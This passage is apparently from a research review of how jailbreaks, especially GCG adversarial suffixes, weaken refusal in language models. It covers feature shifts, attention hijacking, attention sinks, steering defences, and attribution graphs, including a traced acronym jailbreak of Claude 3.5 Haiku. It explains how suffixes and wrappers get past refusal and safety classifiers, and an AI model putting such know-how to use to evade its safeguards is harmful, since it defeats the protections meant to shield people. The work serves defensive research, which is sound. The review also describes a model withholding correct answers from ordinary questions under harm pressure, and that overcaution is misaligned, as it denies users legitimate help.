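Adding a suffix leaves the request's wording unchanged, which avoids the problem of comparing differently worded requests. The readable suffixes lowered refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, even though harm features on the request's own tokens stayed the same. The suffix could still have changed how much information about the harm reached the template tokens.

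Yeo and colleagues also added the suffix one token at a time. In an example from Gemma, the activation of the refusal features fell sharply when the suffix reached a word that framed the request as fiction. After that word, reversing the harm features lowered this activation only slightly further. The researchers infer that such words affect refusal much as weakening the harm features does.

However, the second intervention had less refusal activation to suppress, because only 28% remained after the 72% fall. Even if reversing the harm features still halved the remainder, it would lower activation by only 14 more percentage points, compared with about 50 without the suffix. The result would support Yeo and colleagues' interpretation only if the harm features had also lost influence over the remaining activation. They give no results for random suffixes or for suffixes that failed, so it is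 also unclear how much of the fall any added text would cause.

### A thousand concepts before and after a GCG suffix

GCG succeeded against some of the models in *From Stories to Features* (October 2026). The paper built concept vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as pursuing a goal honestly and exploiting the reward for it. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing one side and 1,000 matched stories expressing the other. None of the vectors came from jailbreaks, so they could not simply reflect the quirks of a particular attack.

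The team used a faster version of GCG to find a suffix for each of 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They averaged the activations at the last template token over all requests, and computed the change in cosine similarity to each concept vector $v$:

$$\Delta c = \cos(\bar{h}_{\text{request}}, v) - \cos(\bar{h}_{\text{request+suffix}}, v)$$

A positive value means the suffix moved the average activation away from the named concept and towards its opposite. The layer reported for each concept is the one with the largest change.

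| Model | Attack success without suffix | Attack success with suffix | Largest change in cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5% | 56.9% | 0.202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 38.1% | 0.152 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 0.153 |

In Qwen, the ten largest shifts were all from some form of refusal to some form of compliance, such as from refusing harmful content to generating it. Llama shifted most towards "preference-model gaming" (exploiting the system that scores a model's replies) and towards pursuing a proxy objective instead of the true one. Gemma shifted most towards disclosing secrets during role-play. The researchers think these results show interpretable structure in unreadable inputs.

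The shifts are less specific than their names suggest, because many of the vectors point in similar directions. The researchers estimated how many independent directions the set effectively contains, using

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along their $i$-th principal direction. If ten directions each held a tenth, $N$ would be 10. For the 1,036 vectors in Qwen, it was 10.3. Six directions held 64% of the total, although it took 46 to reach 90%. Ten high-ranking concepts may therefore be ten measurements of much the same change.

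This may explain why Llama's list includes shifts from inclusive to exclusive design and from removing barriers to erecting them, which have no obvious connection to a harmful request. Nine of the ten shifts run from an admirable quality to a less admirable one, and the exception runs from guilt to innocence. In all three models, the strongest shared direction separates good conduct from bad, with collaboration at one end and sabotage at the other. A single movement along this direction could produce most of the list, even if the model represents nothing about proxy objectives. Removing the strongest shared directions and ranking the concepts again could test this.

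The choice of concepts also limits what the method can find. The researchers chose them for their relevance to AI safety, so it isn't surprising that the concepts that shifted most are safety-related. The list also includes broader traits, such as warmth and formality, and refusal outranked these in Qwen, which is some evidence that the selection doesn't fully explain the result. But a feature missing from the list would show up in the readings only through its overlap with listed concepts.

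A more basic problem is that each vector has opposite behaviours at its two ends. Suppose a plain request has a similarity of 0.2 to "refusing bioweapon assistance" and the suffix lowers this to 0. The method records a shift of 0.2 towards providing such assistance, even if nothing related to providing it became active. The published rankings give only the size of the change, so they don't show whether the suffix suppressed refusal or added something harmful.

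The appendix describing the experiment includes no control suffix, only a comparison of requests with and without the optimised one, so a random string might cause part of the shift. The results for Gemma make this a serious concern, because its largest shift matched Llama's although about 90% of the attacks on it failed. Cosine similarities are not strictly comparable between models, but the experiment averages over successes and failures, so Gemma's average must mostly reflect failed attacks. By contrast, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that their least successful suffixes barely reduced similarity to the refusal direction.

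### Steering against the shifts

The researchers then tested whether undoing the shifts would stop the attacks. They took the five concepts that shifted most at a layer about 80% of the way through each model, and steered with one at a time at the last template token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\lVert x \rVert\,v$$

Here $v$ has length one. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation, and adding it turns the activation by about 27° if the two are perpendicular. A separate model, StrongREJECT, scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores on AdvBench.

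| Model | Suffix, no steering | Steered against the shift | Steered in random directions | Steered further along the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 | 0.549 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 | 0.363 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.110 |

On Qwen, steering against the shift nearly eliminated harmful replies. Random steering produced about a third of that reduction, so some of the attacks were easy to disrupt. On Llama, random steering had almost no effect, but steering against the shift still left more than half of the original score. Each random result averages only three directions. The five concept vectors also probably overlap a good deal, so they aren't five independent confirmations.

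The same steering hardly affected harmless requests, with refusals never exceeding 0.6% on 100 ordinary instructions. This partly answers the objection that adding enough of a refusal direction makes a model refuse anything, because the vectors stopped attacks at a strength that rarely made the model refuse ordinary requests. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a stricter test, since ordinary instructions start far from refusal. Comparing the concept vectors with the standard refusal direction would also help show whether they represent anything more specific than refusal, as their names suggest.

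Steering further along the shift helped the attacks surprisingly little. Qwen's score never rose above 0.586 at any strength tested, although 43% of the attacks on it had failed. If those attacks had only lacked a stronger push in these directions, many of them should have succeeded once it was added. Part of the explanation may be that any large change disrupts a reply. A single push at one token, late in the network, may also come after the start of the reply is largely determined. If these explanations are not enough, a successful suffix must do something that these vectors do not measure.

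### How a wrapper changes the request's own features

Some jailbreaks place text before the request, which can change how the model represents the request itself. Assogba and colleagues measured this change with a method called CC-Delta. They used five attacks that repeat the request word for word inside a longer prompt, such as a persona prompt, and compared SAE features on the same tokens with and without the surrounding text. For a request of $T$ tokens, the difference is

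$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{z}_t$$

where $z_t$ holds the feature strengths on token $t$ of the plain request and $\tilde{z}_t$ those on the matching token inside the jailbreak. This avoids the different wording that complicates Yeo and colleagues' comparison of disguised and plain requests. For a suffix added after the request, however, $d$ would be zero for every feature. The study included no GCG attacks, and its method for selecting features could not be applied to them without changes.

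From 2,020 pairs of prompts, the researchers selected features that changed consistently. They discarded any feature that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since this probably reflected the general format of the prompts. For each of the others, they tested whether the typical change differed from zero, and corrected for the tens of thousands of features tested. They then ranked the features that passed by

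$$R = \frac{|\mathrm{median}(d)|}{\mathrm{std}(d)}$$

so that a modest change in the same direction on most requests could outrank a large but erratic one.

The selection allowed for increases and decreases, but all 25 top-ranked features in Llama-3.1-8B decreased. Only six of them still fired on any training example with the jailbreak. Assogba and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks often suppress features that the request normally activates instead of introducing new ones.

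These are probably not harm features. The top-ranked one has a label about freedom of speech, which might be relevant, but others have labels about music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes, and four have no label. Twenty of the 25 had almost the same average strength on plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.0, which suggests they may share a single cause.

The request's position may cause some of these changes. A plain request comes at the start of the user's message, but a wrapper puts other text first, so features that respond to an opening word would disappear in any wrapper, even a harmless one. The 95% rule would remove only those that disappeared in nearly every pair. Placing the same requests inside harmless text of similar length would show how many of the changes are specific to jailbreaks.

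### What CC-Delta steering adds

To defend the model, Assogba and colleagues steered the selected features back towards their levels on plain requests. They compared this with dense steering, which steers the raw activations in the same way, without an SAE. The most demanding test used PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt in response to the model's replies. The researchers had not used PAIR to select features. The table gives safety scores, where 1 means no harmful content. Each score is for the method's safest setting that lowered general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency by no more than 0.25 each.

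| Model | No defence | Dense steering | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.341 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.275 | 0.629 |

With a stricter limit of 0.10, the gains against the other twelve attacks were smaller. On Llama, CC-Delta raised the score from 0.675 to 0.741, while a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly raised it to 0.773 with almost no loss of ability. On Gemma-2-9B, CC-Delta and dense steering scored nearly the same, at 0.705 and 0.701.

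Comparing CC-Delta with dense steering is still informative because both methods make the same kind of change. An SAE's decoder is linear apart from a constant, so adding fixed amounts to chosen features has the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the activation. The SAE helps choose that vector. Dense steering includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts, while CC-Delta can leave out the inconsistent ones. When the researchers removed either the statistical selection or the token matching on Llama, the model lost more general ability for a given gain in safety.

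Effective steering usually needed tens to hundreds of features. This suggests that the effect of these jailbreaks is spread over many dictionary features, although the SAE may also have split one property of the model into many features. Across 13 SAEs for the Gemma models, neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted how well the steering worked.

### Features that act as backups

These studies mostly identify features that are active on a plain harmful request and test whether an attack suppresses them. This could miss features that activate only when others are suppressed. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such backup features from a search for sets of features whose removal made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests.

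Of the features the researchers identified, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Llama complied with about 600 of 861 requests when the researchers removed both the active and inactive features, but with only 372 when they removed just the active ones. This is surprising because removing an inactive feature should have no effect. They infer that removing the active features switched on some of the inactive ones, which then kept the model refusing. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma.

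An example with invented numbers shows how backup features could make an attack fail. Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal is above 5. Its main features supply 8 when active, and its backups supply 6, but only when the main features are inactive. An attack that silences only the main features leaves a signal of 6, so the model still refuses. Someone who measured only the main features would see complete suppression and wrongly predict a jailbreak.

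It is less clear whether an attack could trigger these backups. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features switched on at system tokens after the removal, and about 97% of those did so at the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token comes before everything the user writes, so no prompt can change its activations, and the researchers could do so only by editing the model directly. The evidence from Gemma is more relevant to attacks because its backups fired on a wider range of tokens. The beginning token still had the largest share, but that was only 16%.

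The backup features plausibly write along the same direction as the main refusal features, because Prakash and colleagues drew their initial candidates from features close to the refusal direction. This would explain why removing that one direction is enough to disable refusal despite the backups, since the removal would block both groups. An input that lowered the total along the direction would then have to overcome both.

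The labels of individual features are unreliable here too. Most of the features had labels about programming or punctuation. The researchers also sorted Llama's features by the types of harmful request that activated them, and asked three people to sort a sample using the features' labels and the passages that activated them most. The two classifications agreed only 13.4% of the time. Interventions on sets of features are therefore better evidence than the labels.

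### Silencing refusal, hiding harm or adding something else

The evidence favours weakened refusal as the main effect of readable attacks. Refusal features separated successful attacks from failed ones in both of Yeo and colleagues' models, and they fell further than the measured loss of harm features seems to explain. Attacks that rewrite the request or surround it with other text may also succeed partly by hiding the harm, to a degree that varies between models. For GCG, the shifts in Qwen and the steering results are compatible with weakened refusal, but the concept vectors cannot distinguish weakened refusal from an added tendency to comply.

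None of these studies was well suited to detecting features that an attack adds. Yeo and colleagues measured only features they had already linked to refusal. Assogba and colleagues could have found new features, but only on the request's tokens, not on the template tokens, where the model prepares its reply. Two findings still give some reason to expect such features. In Llama, 60% of the refusal activation remained when disguised requests succeeded, so either the partial drop was enough or something else outweighed the remaining activation. Zhao and colleagues' suffixes for numbered points also suggest that a tendency to follow an ordinary format can overcome refusal.

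Researchers could test whether successful GCG suffixes depend on the features they activate as well as on weakened refusal. They would switch off the features that rise only under successful suffixes and leave the refusal features at their lowered level. If the model refused again, the attack would have depended on both.

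## How the suffix's signal reaches the model's reply

An optimised suffix can weaken refusal only if information the model computes at the suffix's tokens reaches the tokens where it prepares and writes the reply. This information must pass through attention at least once, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Researchers trace the path by cutting connections, swapping activations between prompts, or drawing a graph of which features activate which others.

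### Cutting connections and swapping activations

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For token $i$, a head gives every token $j$ up to that point a score $s_{ij}$, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums what it copies from each token:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,W x_j$$

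Here $x_j$ is the normalised activation on token $j$, and the matrix $W$ determines what the head copies from it.

Attention knockout tests whether an attack depends on a particular attention connection. The researcher runs the model on a successful attack, sets the attention scores for that connection to minus infinity so that their weights become zero, and checks whether the model still complies. The other weights grow because they must still add up to 1. Suppose a template token gives the suffix a weight of 0.6, the request 0.1 and everything else 0.3. Cutting off the suffix raises the request's weight to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the model then refuses, the cause could be the loss of the suffix's signal or the extra attention to the request.

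In activation patching, a researcher records the model's activations on a reference prompt, then runs the model on a target prompt and replaces chosen activations with the recorded ones. If the output moves towards the reference output, those activations carry some of the information that differs between the prompts. Patching is less likely than steering to push a feature to an unnatural strength, because the patched values come from a real prompt.

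### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues applied these methods to GCG, using more than 1,000 suffixes on Gemma 2. The attacks failed when the template tokens couldn't attend to the suffix. This was nearly guaranteed for the first word of the reply, because the model predicts that word from the last template token, whose activation is then almost the same as for the request alone. It is more informative that the attacks didn't recover later in the reply, since the reply's own tokens could still attend to the suffix.

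They also patched activations in 300 pairs of prompts and concluded that GCG depends on information passing from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply. They call this attention hijacking because the suffix takes over much of what those tokens receive through attention.

To measure it, they split the attention output at a template token into the contributions of the tokens it came from. If $c_{ij}$ is the vector that token $i$ receives from token $j$, summed over all heads in a layer, the total is $y_i = \sum_j c_{ij}$. The dominance score measures how much of this total the suffix supplies. The contributions are vectors and can partly cancel, so the measure has to take their direction into account. One way to write such a share, for the set $S$ of suffix tokens, is

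$$D_i = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in S} c_{ij}\right)^{\top} y_i}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2}$$

If the total has length 10 and the suffix contributes 7 units along the total's direction, the suffix's share is 0.7. The share is more informative than the attention weight alone, because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute little if the vector copied from it is short.

Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 and 0.62 on Qwen2.5. Squaring these values gives 0.30 and 0.38, so most of the variation between suffixes has other causes. When Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the hijacking in Gemma 2, attack success fell from 60% to 9%. This drop is better evidence that dominance contributes to the jailbreak than the correlations are. Dominance measures the size of the suffix's contribution but not its effect on the model's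 later processing.

### Lost attention or an added signal

A dominant suffix could prevent refusal in two ways. It could take attention away from the request, so that less information about the harm reaches the template tokens, or it could add a signal of its own that makes refusal less likely. Arditi and colleagues saw attention move from the request to the suffix as activation along the refusal direction weakened, which is compatible with both explanations.

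*Attention Slipping* (2025) favours the first explanation. It reports that attention to the unsafe request falls during jailbreaks, and that two existing defences work better the more of this attention they restore. Its own defence, Attention Sharpening, rescales the attention scores on the user's prompt by a temperature $\tau$:

$$\alpha_{ij} \propto e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$$

Setting $\tau$ below 1 shifts weight from low-scoring tokens to high-scoring ones. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau = 1$, but 0.88 and 0.12 at $\tau = 0.5$. This sharpening helps when the request has the higher score, but it strengthens the suffix in any head where the suffix scores higher. The defence should therefore be less reliable against suffixes that hijack attention strongly.

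*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* gives evidence that the suffix adds a signal. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionately high attention from later tokens, as punctuation and the first token of a text often do. The paper finds that suffix tokens tend to become sinks, and that weakening their influence reduces attack success by up to 84%. It also finds that the sinks change the activation along the refusal direction, and that these changes accumulate over the layers until the activation is much less aligned with refusal.

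These explanations can both be true of the same attack. One way to separate them would be to delete only the vectors copied from the suffix and leave all the attention weights unchanged, so that the request keeps its reduced weight. The model would still comply if lost attention were enough to explain the jailbreak, but would refuse if the attack needed the suffix's own contribution.

### Early neurons and later attention

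*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* reports that separately optimised GCG suffixes converge on a small set of early MLP neurons in four BERT-family safety classifiers, which are transformers that label text instead of writing replies. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on attention hijacking, but the circuit it describes also relies on attention. The adversarial signal forms in the early MLP layers at the suffix's positions, and attention then carries it to other positions.

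The two accounts therefore look like two stages of one path. An MLP processes each token separately, so neurons on the suffix can't affect the template tokens without attention. Attention, in turn, depends on what earlier layers have computed. A head calculates its score from a query vector on the receiving token and a key vector on the source token:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

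where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. Early neurons on a suffix token change its activation, which changes the keys in later layers, so they could be what makes the suffix attract so much attention. The paper does find that the signal travels through the keys at suffix positions.

Nobody seems to have shown that both stages occur in the same chat model. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not study the role of the MLPs. In BERT models, every token can attend to every other, so a suffix can change how the classifier represents the request, which is impossible in a chat model that processes tokens from left to right. A chat model also has to start a reply and continue it, while a classifier only chooses a label.

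A researcher could test the connection in a chat model by patching the early MLP outputs from a failed suffix into a run on a successful suffix of the same length, then measuring dominance. If dominance and compliance both fell, the neurons would be causing the hijacking. If the model refused but dominance stayed high, the neurons would determine what the suffix transmits rather than how much attention it gets. The test should also include random strings, since Saiyed and colleagues found that these can share as many dictionary features with one another as suffixes do.

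### Restoring a few features

Patching whole activations shows where a signal passes but doesn't identify its features. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, patch one SAE direction on one token at a time. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then searches for the fewest changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak.

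The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until each token of the jailbreak has a partner. Other ways of matching the tokens gave similar results. If $h_j$ is an activation in the jailbreak, $h_o$ its partner in the plain request and $v$ a feature direction of length one, patching along $v$ gives

$$h_j' = h_j + v\,v^{\top}(h_o - h_j)$$

The feature takes its value from the plain request and everything perpendicular to it stays the same. LOCA estimates the effect of each change from a gradient, as Yeo and colleagues did, but separately for each token:

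$$\text{effect} \approx \left(\nabla_{h_j} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\Vert\, p_j)^{\top} v\right)\left((h_o - h_j)^{\top} v\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the jailbreak's probabilities for the first word of the reply, $p_j$, are from those for the plain request, $p_o$. LOCA makes the change estimated to reduce this divergence the most, then recalculates the estimates and repeats.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six changes restored refusal. Two earlier methods, including the one Yeo and colleagues used to find refusal features, usually failed even after 20. Those methods choose all their features at once and average the estimates over tokens, so they can't account for how one change alters the effect of the next.

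The most useful tokens depended on the layer. LOCA mostly changed tokens of the request in early layers, but relied almost entirely on punctuation and template tokens in later ones. This is consistent with information about the request gathering on the template tokens as the model prepares to reply, and may explain why cutting off those tokens is so damaging to a suffix attack.

However, a small set of changes can restore refusal without reversing what the jailbreak altered to succeed. LOCA selects changes for their effect on the reply, so it would choose a strong refusal feature on the last template token even if the attack had worked mainly through something else.

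### Tracing a jailbreak feature by feature

An attribution graph covers more of the path. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the method, which replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This network computes approximately the same outputs as the MLP layers, using sparse, interpretable features. Each active feature is a node in the graph, and each connection shows how much one feature contributed to another on that prompt. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reproduce.

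In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used such graphs to study a human-written jailbreak for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of an innocent phrase and asked the model to combine the initials and explain how to make what they spelled.

In a trace of the model refusing a direct request, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making a bomb, then features for dangerous requests about weapons. Those combined with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant to activate features for harmful requests and refusal, which promoted "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

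In the jailbreak, this chain failed at its first step. For each word of the phrase, the model combined features for that word with features for extracting initials, which made the word's first letter more likely in the output. The letters came together only in the output probabilities. No feature for "bomb" became active beforehand, so the model wrote the word without having represented what the request was about.

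Once "bomb" was in the reply, features for bombs and for how-to requests activated, but they mostly failed to activate the features for harmful requests. Two candidate harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the direct request. The researchers suspected that attention had not connected "bomb" to the instruction to make one. To test this, they activated a feature for making a bomb on the word "bomb", at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. The features for harmful requests then activated, and the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most.

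The next words of the reply, "To make a bomb", finally activated the bomb-making features to about 80% of their level on the direct request. The probability of refusal was still only about 5%, because the model was in the middle of a sentence and strongly favoured grammatical continuations. At the end of the sentence, features for a new sentence combined with those for harmful requests to promote "However", and the model stopped complying.

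When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features but kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When they let the attention patterns change too, the model kept complying. The new-sentence features therefore seem to enable refusal by redirecting attention. The graph misses this effect because attribution graphs treat attention patterns as given and can't show how features produce them.

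A GCG suffix leaves the request in plain words, so the model probably still represents the dangerous subject at the start, and the later steps are more relevant to how the suffix succeeds. Features for a dangerous subject can be active without triggering refusal if attention doesn't connect them properly. Once the model has begun an agreeing reply, it can also continue even after the features for harmful requests have activated. GCG's target opening relies on this tendency.

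### A failed jailbreak with a different path

*Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak* (Anthropic, April 2025) examined a version that spelled out "bomb" in separate letters. The model refused. The researchers had expected the graph to fall between those of the direct request and the successful jailbreak. It did show the letters combining into features for "bomb", which activated features for harmful requests. But it lacked the features for making a bomb, which had been essential to the other refusals.

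If "make" had little influence, replacing it with "detect" should not change the response. As predicted, the model refused the harmless version, and its first sentence wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. The same odd spelling also made it refuse an otherwise ordinary question about detecting a bomb.

A second graph, traced back from the word "creating", showed why the model gave this false description. Features for "bomb" combined with features for refusing to promote a plausible thing to refuse. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the activation of the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of its original level, and the model instead declined to identify or detect specific individuals. When they suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which matched the request.

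The graphs did not show why the spelling caused refusal. When the researchers traced the features for harmful requests backwards, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

They also found that some of their published feature examples were misleading. One feature appeared specific to bomb-making because its examples came from a narrow set of texts. On more varied prompts, it fired just as strongly on a username containing "bomb" and on a question about slang. A path traced through features labeled from such examples would also be misleading.

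### How refusal features redirect attention

Attribution graphs leave out how features affect attention patterns, but Anthropic studied one such effect in its November 2025 update. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions the researchers gave it. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

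The model still represented the right answer. A feature for correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, but the attention heads that normally select the answer no longer picked it reliably. To see why, the researchers separated each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the receiving token and one on the source token. If $u_a$ and $v_b$ are the directions of two such features and $z_{i,a}$ and $z_{j,b}$ their strengths, then, leaving out the error terms and constants, the score is

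$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a,b} z_{i,a}\,z_{j,b}\,\left(u_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K v_b\right)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the queries and keys. A pair of features raises the score if the term in brackets is positive and lowers it if the term is negative.

Normally, a feature for needing an answer interacts positively with the feature for correct answers. Under harm pressure, a "refuse-and-redirect" feature on the receiving token interacts negatively with features for harm on the options. As an invented example, suppose the normal interaction gives the right option a score of 4 and the wrong one 2, and the harm interaction subtracts 3 from the right option and 0.5 from the wrong one. The head then favours the wrong option, 1.5 to 1, although the feature for correct answers hasn't changed.

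Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only the queries of some heads in the middle layers had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer didn't consistently work, but strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, perhaps because the model's choice depends on how harmful one option appears relative to the other.

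These prompts contained no jailbreak, and the model withheld answers instead of giving harmful ones. Still, the experiment shows that a single feature can change which information reaches the output without altering that information at its source. A suffix could do something similar if its tokens activated features that match the template tokens' queries. The harm features on the request would look normal but have less effect where the model prepares its reply.

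### The missing graph of an optimised suffix

No published attribution graph appears to cover a gradient-optimised suffix. The existing jailbreak graphs cover human-written attacks, and some of these graphs have serious weaknesses.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Only four of the attacks succeeded. Success correlated at 0.46 with "path rerouting", the relative change in the strength of the main paths. It did not correlate significantly with the number of features that appeared or disappeared. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks go around safety features instead of suppressing them.

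Their data can't support that conclusion. The suppression measure counted any feature that lost more than half its strength, whether or not it was related to safety. Each attack was paired with a harmless request, such as one about cooking techniques, rather than the same harmful request in plain words, so the features that normally cause a refusal might not have been active in either graph. The graphs also covered only early layers. Without the error nodes, the KL divergence from the real model's predictions rose from 0.0014 to 46.96, so the features alone modeled the computation very poorly. In another 500 pairs, the two graphs had so little in common that path rerouting was measured as zero in every pair.

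Wagle and colleagues also switched off the three features that had grown most in each of the four successful attacks, but this stopped none of them. The researchers suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features, but the chosen features may have had little influence on the reply, since they were selected for how much they had grown. Kumar and Ahuja had more success restoring features to their values on the refused request. The two studies used different models and attacks, so this is only a hint that restoring lost features matters more than removing new ones.

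Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* found features related to security and illegal activity in Gemma-2-2B even while the model complied with a request for a phishing email. Some of its graphs showed no clear connection between features near the input and features near the output. Like Anthropic's graphs, these kept the attention patterns fixed, which may be one reason for the gap.

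A graph that doesn't explain attention patterns would omit a major part of how a GCG suffix works, because attention hijacking depends on those patterns. A useful graph would have to trace what each head copies and also explain the attention scores through pairs of features, as Anthropic did for harm pressure. It could then show whether the suffix's features add a negative input to the refusal features or stop the harm features' positive input from reaching them.

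An attribution graph contains only active features, so a graph of a successful jailbreak can't show why a refusal feature stayed inactive. Researchers could instead start from the refusal features that are active on the same request with a failed suffix, trace their inputs back, and check which of those inputs were weaker or missing with the successful suffix. Large error nodes could still obscure the cause, especially on gibberish, which the transcoder would probably reproduce less accurately than ordinary text.
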